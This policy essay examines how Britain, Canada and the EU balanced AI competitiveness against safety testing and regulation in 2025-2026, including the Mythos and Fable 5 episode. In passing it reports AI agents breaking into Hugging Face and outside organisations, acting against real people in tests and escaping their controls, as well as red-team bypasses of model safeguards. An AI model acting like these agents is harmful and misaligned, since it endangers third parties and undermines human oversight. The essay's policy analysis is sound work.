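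### Laws that governments delay or soften

Giving AISI more money costs OpenAI and Anthropic nothing, and they may welcome the free testing. A legal duty would take up their time and staff and could delay a product. A government can therefore fund safety research while courting these companies, so a rising budget is only weak evidence against crowding out. Passing a law is a harder test because ministers have to impose obligations on companies whose investment they want.

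The claim has more support in the case of regulation. Jonathan Reynolds in Britain and Evan Solomon in Canada both gave the risk of losing out as a reason to hold back on regulation. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but neither man had an obvious motive to invent this one. Reynolds, however, was worried about losing access to good models rather than losing investment. Hospitals and the security services need those models too, so his argument would have some force even in a government that did not care about growth.

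Narayan (2026), another British minister, sounded less reluctant in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising in October to "legislate wherever necessary". He argued that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories but had nobody to enforce them until it created a four-person inspectorate in 1833. Britain now has the opposite problem, with over a hundred expert inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

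South Korea is the best counterexample to the claim that competitiveness always crowds out safety law. Its president asked to triple AI funding in the same winter that a law imposing binding duties on developers took effect. But the law is gentle on domestic industry, with small fines, a grace period and a compute threshold that no Korean company has reached. The pursuit of competitiveness seems to have softened the law without preventing it. In 2026 the EU likewise gave hospitals and employers more time to comply with its AI Act but kept the duties on model developers.

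The British government denies that there is a trade-off. HM Treasury argues that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. It expects the security money to give investors confidence and encourage organisations to use AI. The government's hardware plan of June 2026 also linked secure design to "safe and trustworthy adoption at scale". If this is right, a testing rule in the game would attract investment instead of driving it away, and both states would want one.

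This argument is convincing for risks that fall on the customer. A bank that fears a cyberattack through its AI agent will put off using one, and public money for cyber defence could persuade it to go ahead. The argument is much less convincing for catastrophic risks. A hospital choosing software to read scans has no commercial reason to care whether the underlying model could also help someone make a virus. A government that paid for safety only to encourage adoption would spend too little on such dangers. Businesses may also want something other than more testing. Tarek Nseir, who runs a consultancy, told Koopman that he welcomed the focus on safety but that companies needed clearer guidance.

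### The Paris and Delhi summits, and AISI's new name

Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. France hosted the next full meeting, in Paris in February 2025, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the official programme gave companies no place to present the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul to publish before the summit, and that participants hurriedly arranged their own sessions in hotels around the city. He adds that the organisers put discussion of the new international scientific report on AI safety in a back room, and that an opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Macron announced his €109 billion in investment, and the president of the European Commission followed with a €200 billion fund.

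Ó hÉigeartaigh belonged to the group that felt pushed aside, so his tone is sharper than a neutral observer's. Even so, a host that wanted investment clearly reduced the time for discussing risk. The United States also contributed. The Times reported that Washington had insisted on a final statement with no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. American pressure may explain the weak statement, but not the new name, which France had chosen earlier.

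Britain's refusal to sign the statement does not fit a simple story of growth replacing safety. Britain complained that the statement did too little to address "harder questions around national security" and to clarify global governance. The United States also refused to sign, so Britain may have acted partly to stay close to Washington.

France had also set up INESIA, an evaluation body, at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. Moving evaluation off the main summit agenda made it harder to agree on common rules, but it did not stop governments from testing models. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself advised against trying to bring safety back at the next summit, in India. He thought a meeting on every aspect of AI would produce a muddled compromise, and preferred separate talks among the countries with the most expertise.

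India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, led the British delegation. His message beforehand was about UKRI's £1.6 billion and the uses of AI in cancer care and public services. The emphasis on research is unsurprising, because he was promoting a new research strategy, but the message still shows how far the British pitch had moved since the Bletchley summit, which was convened to discuss safety.

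Ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Anyone who regards biased algorithms as a safety problem can fairly call that a loss. For the risks in the Bletchley declaration, the change was mostly in name. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests that began in November 2023 and continued after the renaming. The institute has also kept working on loss of human control, the subject people most often associate with its old name.

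### Company credits and a lobbying appointment

The new biosecurity lab gets £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in kind from two companies whose models AISI tests. Under the terms in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and hopes to offer access to its models.

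Credits are worth less than cash. The lab can spend them only on the donor's products, and the donor's cost of running a model is probably well below the price it charges. As researchers build their tools around those models, switching to another supplier will become harder. HM Treasury called the support a "vote of confidence" in Britain, a phrase governments use about inward investment. If OpenAI later objected to a British inspection law, ministers would have to consider what might happen to the lab.

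The arrangement has some protection because the lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from AISI, and will not judge whether either company's models are safe. The arrangement also gives British scientists access to models they might not otherwise get, which is part of safety capacity. Close ties to companies can help a state find out more but can also make it less willing to act.

AISI's recent output shows no sign of softening. A few weeks after the announcement, it reported that OpenAI's two newest models could break into AISI's hardest test network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had already given both models its own "Critical" rating for cyber risk. It would be stronger evidence if AISI published a finding that a developer wanted to keep quiet.

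Members of Parliament have also raised concerns about individuals' ties to AI companies. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) contains a letter of 4 September to Kanishka Narayan from Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science and technology committee. She was concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken what she described as a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA. ARIA is a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict could be too serious for Clifford to manage by stepping out of particular decisions.

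These are reasonable questions, but Onwurah did not allege that Clifford had influenced a decision on Anthropic's behalf, and ARIA does not regulate or test Anthropic. The more serious risk is that officials who hope to work for a developer will hesitate to offend it. That would be very hard to detect, so rules on outside jobs have to prevent it. For now, the evidence that closeness to developers weakens safety work is limited to motive and opportunity, with no known case of a weaker test or a suppressed result.

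### Whether incidents explain more than competitiveness

British AI policy changed direction during 2026. In the spring the government promised that Britain would "win" the AI race, in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. On 8 June it held a summit on AI adoption. According to techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026), the aim was to take AI "out of the lab" and make Britain the fastest adopter in the G7. By late October two-thirds of the money on the Treasury's list was for security.

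Competition for investment did not ease over those months, so it cannot explain the change. Incidents involving AI agents are a more likely explanation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and agents in AISI's own tests acted against real people. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the October money to growing concern after incidents of this kind. Some of the spending is for a unit focused on agents that escape their controls, as agents had done that summer.

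A warning about a threat that had not yet harmed anyone seems to have had less effect. In April the UK security minister told a cyber conference that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws during testing (*Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). He wanted the government and industry to work together on defence. Yet the main AI event in June was still about adoption.

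The change of leadership may also explain the extra security spending. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and Healey delivered his first Budget in October. New leaders often change priorities, and these two might have spent more on security even without the summer's incidents. Burnham told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office, which suggests that events influenced him, but the change of leader and the incidents came too close together to separate their effects.

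Pressure grew in November, when a cyberattack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

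AISI's leaders then warned Burnham about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their view that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

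The letter counts against the idea that promoting AI has silenced Britain's testers. AISI is part of a ministry that also promotes the AI industry, yet it told the prime minister that the industry's methods of control might fail. He asked it to publish the letter the next day. But the warning also suited him, because he was about to propose international standards and wanted other countries to take them seriously.

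Incidents explain fairly well when Britain spent more on safety, but the fear of losing investment or access to models better explains why Britain and Canada have preferred spending money to imposing duties. The Hugging Face break-in led Onwurah to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough, but three months later Reynolds was still arguing against a dedicated British law. Canada's government knew about the same incidents, yet on 29 October, the day after the British Budget, it announced its investment in Cohere with only a vague safety condition.

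Waiting for incidents is also risky because, as de Zoete and Burnikell warned in their letter, clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might become available only "once it is already under way". A government can improve its defences against cyberattacks after each of many small incidents, but loss of control over a self-improving system might not be preceded by any incident small enough to learn from. Preparing for it means giving testers access and legal powers before anything has gone wrong, when companies and economic ministries can most easily object.

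On 30 November the UK government announced an AI cabinet committee under Burnham, a review of departments' cyber defences and a plan to take AI safety to the G20. The government asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, which they remained free to decline.

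## What early access to models gives, and how it was cut off in June 2026

In November, Burnham's government offered developers help with evaluation. Developers get skilled testers for free, and in return Britain sees a model before the public does. This arrangement came under heavy strain in June 2026, when a US government order took two of Anthropic's most powerful models off the market worldwide three days after their release. AISI had tested both before they were released.

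### What each side gets

Early access gives a government time to prepare. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That revision raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster forecast. A government without its own testers would have had to rely on the companies' claims about this progress.

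Governments can also use test results to advise hospitals, banks and power companies. After the Mythos tests, the British government and its National Cyber Security Centre told companies and regulators how to prepare. According to Hansard, a minister told the Lords in June that many basic precautions, including regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, make such models less effective. The AI Security Institute has also run exercises with national security agencies to help them plan for new capabilities.

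The state may also be able to influence the model's safeguards. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their models' safeguards, as Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

AISI's red team helps developers by finding faults that criminals might otherwise find first. A government's findings also carry more weight with customers than a company's own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on its June models, reproduces AISI's results at length and states that outside testers' findings contribute to the company's launch decisions. But Anthropic also had private firms attack its safeguards, and it works with American government testers, so AISI is not its only source of such testing.

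### From Mythos Preview to the June releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations used it to find and repair flaws in important software.

AISI's test supported that caution. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on AISI's small test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it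 would succeed against a well-defended system.

Other governments could read these results. Canada did not yet have the model, but The Logic cited the results in its coverage of Mythos and reported that the central bank had called banks and regulators together to discuss the threat to the financial system. Global News reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had met Anthropic and praised it for working with defenders first.

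Canada got access on 2 June, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing to roughly 200 organisations. Winter-Levy counts fifteen partner countries in the expansion. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported that Canada's access ran through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Canada could use an existing model to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems, which was useful, but AISI could examine the next model before its release and tell Anthropic what was wrong with it.

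Anthropic planned to release that next model in two forms. Mythos 5 would go to Glasswing partners without its cyber safeguards. Fable 5, the same underlying model, would go to the public with extra filters that pass risky requests to an older, weaker model.

AISI received early versions of Mythos 5 and the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It found Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and on a network with some basic defences it reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model. Within a few days, AISI's red team found ways round some of Fable 5's safeguards, but these bypasses did not work reliably on long tasks.

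Anthropic released both models on 9 June, while AISI was still testing. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged AISI's progress against the safeguards and argued that no company can make such safeguards perfect. For further protection, it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and it would store business customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate attacks. Outsiders had spent about 1,000 hours attacking similar safeguards in a public contest without finding a general way past them.

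This was a reasonable case for release. AISI called its findings interim and warned that they did not show whether Fable 5's safeguards were stronger or weaker than those of other models. The findings Anthropic published contain no request for a delay. But AISI described its testing window as "compressed". Anthropic chose the date, and wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could.

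### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the US Commerce Department, which uses such letters to notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter meant Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

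Some early coverage linked the order to AISI because the head of its red team had posted about the Fable 5 tests on 9 June. Two days after the order, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the connection was unclear. Anthropic later attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found their own way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models already on the market could do everything the Amazon report demonstrated.

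The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The company therefore switched off both models for every customer and kept its other models available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is why accounts also differ on who lost access, though both are correct. Winter-Levy writes that the US government cut off foreign access, while the British minister told the Lords that the models were unavailable everywhere, including in the United States. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that even parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, lost Mythos 5. Some of the earliest Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, according to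 TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

Nationality mattered more when access returned.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved US organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations at first, with talks under way about foreign partners | The public, worldwide |

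On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, all American. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Sources also disagree about whether AISI was the only tester from outside the United States. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, call it the only non-American body with early access to the Mythos models. The minister told the Lords only that it was one of "a handful of organisations". Anthropic's system card supports her wording, since it credits several private testers, one of them anonymous, without giving their nationalities. Some of these firms tested an older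 model with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5. AISI is the only foreign government body the card names as a tester, so it was probably the only foreign government tester, but nobody has shown that it was the only foreign tester.

### Reactions in London, Ottawa and Brussels

The House of Lords discussed the order on 16 June, while both models were still off. One peer pointed out that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. He asked the government to give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain. Another peer wanted AISI to draw up "red lines" for the AI bill that Labour had promised.

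The minister promised neither. She replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies and regulators, and she repeated its preference for leaving AI to existing regulators. She had been asked about stopping a dangerous model, but her answer was about preparing for one. She said Britain was in touch with the US government, but she would not comment on its export decisions. A third peer defended Washington, saying it had used the law available to it to deal with a security flaw and had cut off American companies too.

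A power to delay launches in Britain would have given limited protection, because criminals abroad could still have used Fable 5 to attack a British hospital. To protect the hospital, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back everywhere until AISI was satisfied. It might have done so if launching without Britain had been expensive or awkward, but the power could not have guaranteed this. A delay only in Britain would have worked much better against risks to users themselves, such as bad medical advice.

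The order came ten days after Solomon announced the Canadian government's access to Mythos. SC Media UK reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because some of its software developers were based in Canada and had lost access to the models. In the autumn, Ottawa invested in Cohere and introduced higher subsidies for Canadian-owned computing. The order was at most one reason for these measures, since Ottawa had been paying for sovereign compute since 2024.

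The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and about three months after Britain's AISI had seen the model. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use. The EU waited longer even though it has a far larger market than Britain and a binding AI law, which shows that a developer may prefer testers it already knows and trusts. The delay does not prove that legal powers are useless for getting access, because the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act and had only just gained its powers.

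Analysts in London worried more about what Washington might do next. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the order could begin a wider effort to treat AI development as a security matter. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the American approach as volatile and argues that it undercuts safety in other countries. A hospital or bank can plan around a permanent restriction more easily than around one imposed without notice and lifted 18 days later.

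### How much influence the access gave Britain

The June case offers little evidence that AISI's findings changed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep working with AISI on the safeguards and may have made changes it has not described, but the only fix it has described in detail responded to Amazon's report. Working with the US government, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It did so even though it considered the technique minor and the filter would block more harmless requests. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to hurry because it could not sell Fable 5 until the US government was satisfied, and AISI could not apply that kind of pressure.

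AISI's findings did not change the release date either, though AISI may not have asked for a delay. Anthropic launched the model knowing that the tests were unfinished, and British law imposed no penalty for doing so. The Commerce Department acted only after the launch, but it got the model taken off the market within hours.

Privileged access did not protect Britain from the cut-off either. British customers lost both models along with everyone else, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Anthropic had mentioned its work with AISI when it defended Fable 5 on 12 June, but the order stayed in place. When the controls ended, the official endorsement Anthropic cited came from AISI's American counterpart. It is unclear from the company's statements and the minister's answers whether AISI could continue its own tests during the 18 days. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security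 Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by late July.

Weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations did get access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* attributes this to the Financial Times, which described it as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic had not given a reason when the story appeared. A likely explanation is the White House's request that month to withhold new models from AISI. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

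Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, concluded that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". He thinks that the US government increasingly regards America's lead in AI as a security asset, and that it may come to see a network of foreign testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The two views are hard to combine, because if McBride is right, a British law requiring such testing could provoke the US government as well as the developers.

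AISI's defenders can reasonably reply that the institute exists to find out what models can do, and that it did this well in 2026. British organisations had about eight weeks between its published results on Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, enough time for a competent company to install updates and tighten its access controls. The June order also affected American companies and intelligence analysts, so Britain's failure to escape it is weak evidence that Washington places little value on AISI. AISI also seems to have kept some early access. In September, when Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

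Cavanaugh and Singer consider privileged access useful for economic growth as well as national security. They write that an industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around AISI to check AI systems. Some of those jobs would probably exist anyway, because companies that buy AI need someone to check it. But a British firm that can learn from AISI's methods has an advantage over a foreign rival that cannot.

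The defenders of early access are right that it is worth having, and Britain would be foolish to give it up just because it falls short of a veto. But their case rests mostly on the value of information, and much of that information helps other countries equally once AISI publishes it, as the coverage in Canada showed. Britain keeps for itself a head start of days or weeks, the details too dangerous to publish, and staff who have handled the newest models.

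Britain has some influence with developers because a company that refuses AISI access loses good testers and some credibility. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. So far, a developer that turns to American testers instead probably gets a less thorough test.

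That advantage may shrink. On 30 June Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside official testers and a lot of computing power. It made no matching promise to Britain in that announcement. If American testers become as good as AISI's, Anthropic will lose less by leaving AISI out, and Britain will need to offer something else the company values.

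## Whether market rules can move frontier developers

Frontier developers like having skilled testers, but they need customers, which every middle power has. A government can therefore require developers to assess a model's risks, test it or report accidents as a condition of selling it there. A developer can respond by meeting the condition everywhere, meeting it only in that country, leaving the market, or asking the US government to get the rule withdrawn.

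### What each response costs

Some invented figures show when each response is cheapest. Suppose a developer makes €2 billion a year in profit in the EU, which then requires a new safeguard. Adding it to the single model the company sells worldwide would cost €300 million a year, mainly because it would block some harmless requests and drive customers away. Using it only in the EU would reduce that loss to €50 million, but a separate EU version would cost another €400 million.

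| Response | Cost per year | What makes it the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | €300m | One version of the model costs less than two |
| Comply only in the EU | €450m | The rule concerns paperwork, or a filter that is easy to switch on by country |
| Leave the EU | €2,000m | The market is small or the rule is very expensive |
| Ask Washington for help, and comply everywhere if that fails | €160m on average | The foreign government fears American retaliation |

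The last figure assumes that lobbying costs €10 million and has a 50 percent chance of success. If the lobbying fails, the company still pays the €300 million. With these costs, lobbying is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above about 3 percent. The company can also keep complying while it lobbies, so an American complaint about a rule is poor evidence that companies are about to leave.

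In a country where the company made only €200 million, leaving would cost less than either form of compliance. Britain, Canada and South Korea are much smaller markets than the EU, so developers are more likely to leave them if they write expensive rules of their own. They would do better to copy conditions that developers already meet for the EU. This would give them information and a legal power they now lack, though it would not make the models safer.

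### The Brussels effect and divisible compliance

EU rules spread abroad without foreign legislation when companies find it cheapest to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. The standard example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their systems for collecting consent and storing data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for users outside the EU.

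Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI is different because compliance is divisible. A developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and customers elsewhere whatever their own law requires. Producing two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, since reducing their risks may eventually mean changing the model itself. Even then, the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to affect the design.

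Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Adapting a model for each market is expensive, so a company that signs the code will follow it worldwide.

These two positions share the expectation that EU rules will influence frontier models most, but they differ on how much of the code a company could confine to Europe. That varies by measure. An incident report to Brussels changes nothing in Canada, while a change in how the company trains the model reaches every customer. Filters like those on Fable 5 fall in between, since a company could in principle set them differently in each country. Tests required only by the EU still have some effect abroad, because a developer that finds a serious fault knows about it before selling the model anywhere.

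### Who signed the Code of Practice

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Cohere had also signed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported more signatories in the first batch, but none of the large developers it named has dropped out.

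Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the law's requirements on transparency and copyright. If safety measures were the most burdensome part of the code, one would expect a reluctant company to skip that chapter and sign the others. Copyright may worry developers more, because disclosing what they trained on could help people sue them.

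Meta refused to sign at all. No major Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list of signatories. South Korea's Naver and Samsung are also missing, although both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not, so a signature mostly shows that a company means to keep selling in Europe and considers the code the easiest way to prove compliance. It is weak evidence that the code changed how anyone builds models, because several signatories had already promised safety frameworks in Seoul, and California's frontier AI law also applies to the largest American developers.

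Meta's conduct is more informative because it rejected the code and stayed in the market. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the numbers others need to run it. Publishing them could reduce the documents Meta owes the EU, but this exemption for open models probably matters little here, because a model as capable as Meta describes would almost certainly count as a systemic risk.

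Meta does accept some commitments when it can write them. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted a voluntary AI accord for the White House in the autumn of 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU's code, attended the event but did not sign the accord. Companies differ in which government they want to please, so Meta may resist a rule that OpenAI accepts.

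### Products that reached Europe late

Developers have sometimes delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after most other countries. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle both images and text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It also postponed its AI assistant there after the Irish data protection authority objected to its plans to train on Europeans' posts, then released it in March 2025 with fewer features. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU for several months and blamed EU competition law.

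These cases show that the threat to withhold a product is sometimes real. But they arose mainly from privacy and competition law, and all of them began before the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also concerns privacy. Privacy law can be unusually hard for developers to satisfy because, unlike a duty to assess the risk of cyberattacks, it may limit the data they need to train or improve a product.

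Safety duties have not kept the strongest models out of Europe so far. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 worldwide in July 2026, almost a year after those duties took effect. But the EU could not fine anyone until August, so the period since then is a better guide to whether the duties keep models out.

### Four months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*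 reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says there were more than 30 recipients but gives the date as 1 September.

The Commission became more forceful as news of incidents with AI agents spread. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

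In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that got into three outside organisations during tests. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report. A developer that controlled what the office could see might have provided nothing more.

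In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

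The legal case is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission's best argument may be that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act covers this. If the experts are right, the EU can regulate a model once it is on sale but has much less control over the tests in which agents have caused some of the most worrying incidents.

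So far the AI Office has obtained answers, but there is no public record that it has fined a developer or ordered one to change a model. Four months is too short to call that a failure. The EU took two years to impose a fine in its first case under its law on online platforms, which it opened against Musk's social network X in December 2023. But a model may be obsolete within two years, so the office will need to use its quicker powers, such as ordering a company to fix a fault.

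Verification is another weakness. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check these, including those about compute use and test results. Until it can, writing a reassuring report may be cheaper for a developer than building a safer model.

### How large a fine could be

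For companies with worldwide turnover above €500 million, the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of that turnover in the previous financial year. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $12 billion. South Korea's maximum fine is the same small sum for every company.

| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for Alphabet | About $12bn | About $20,000 |
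| Time Alphabet takes to earn that much revenue | 11 days | Under 2 seconds |

The EU's maximum fine for Alphabet, about $12 billion, is about 600,000 times South Korea's. No large developer would change a model to avoid the Korean fine, so one that obeyed the Korean act would do so for another reason, such as its reputation or its relations with the ministry. Alphabet could not ignore the EU fine, because even a one-in-ten chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $1.2 billion.

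Real fines are usually well below the maximum, and the EU bases that maximum on the previous year's revenue, which benefits companies that grow quickly. If a developer's revenue rose from $10 billion one year to $40 billion the next, a fine in the second year could be at most $300 million, less than 1 percent of that year's sales.

A company would not necessarily avoid a fine by delaying. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Developers may worry more about the office's power to take a model off the market than about any fine, since removal would cost the company in the hypothetical example above €2 billion a year.

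### American pressure on foreign digital rules

The US government has often taken up the complaints of American technology companies. Bertuzzi reported that in August 2025 it accused the Commission of forcing them to sign the Code of Practice. Most US pressure that year concerned taxes and rules for online platforms.

| Target | American pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU | On 25 August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered unfair | The EU kept its laws and fined Google €2.95bn on 5 September; it had promised on 21 August not to charge websites for using telecoms networks |
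| UK | The US objected to Britain's digital services tax, and paused a technology agreement in December 2025 amid disputes over digital rules and food standards | Britain had kept the tax in its trade deal of May 2025 and did not drop it that year |
| Canada | On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax | Canada dropped the tax two days later, and the talks resumed |
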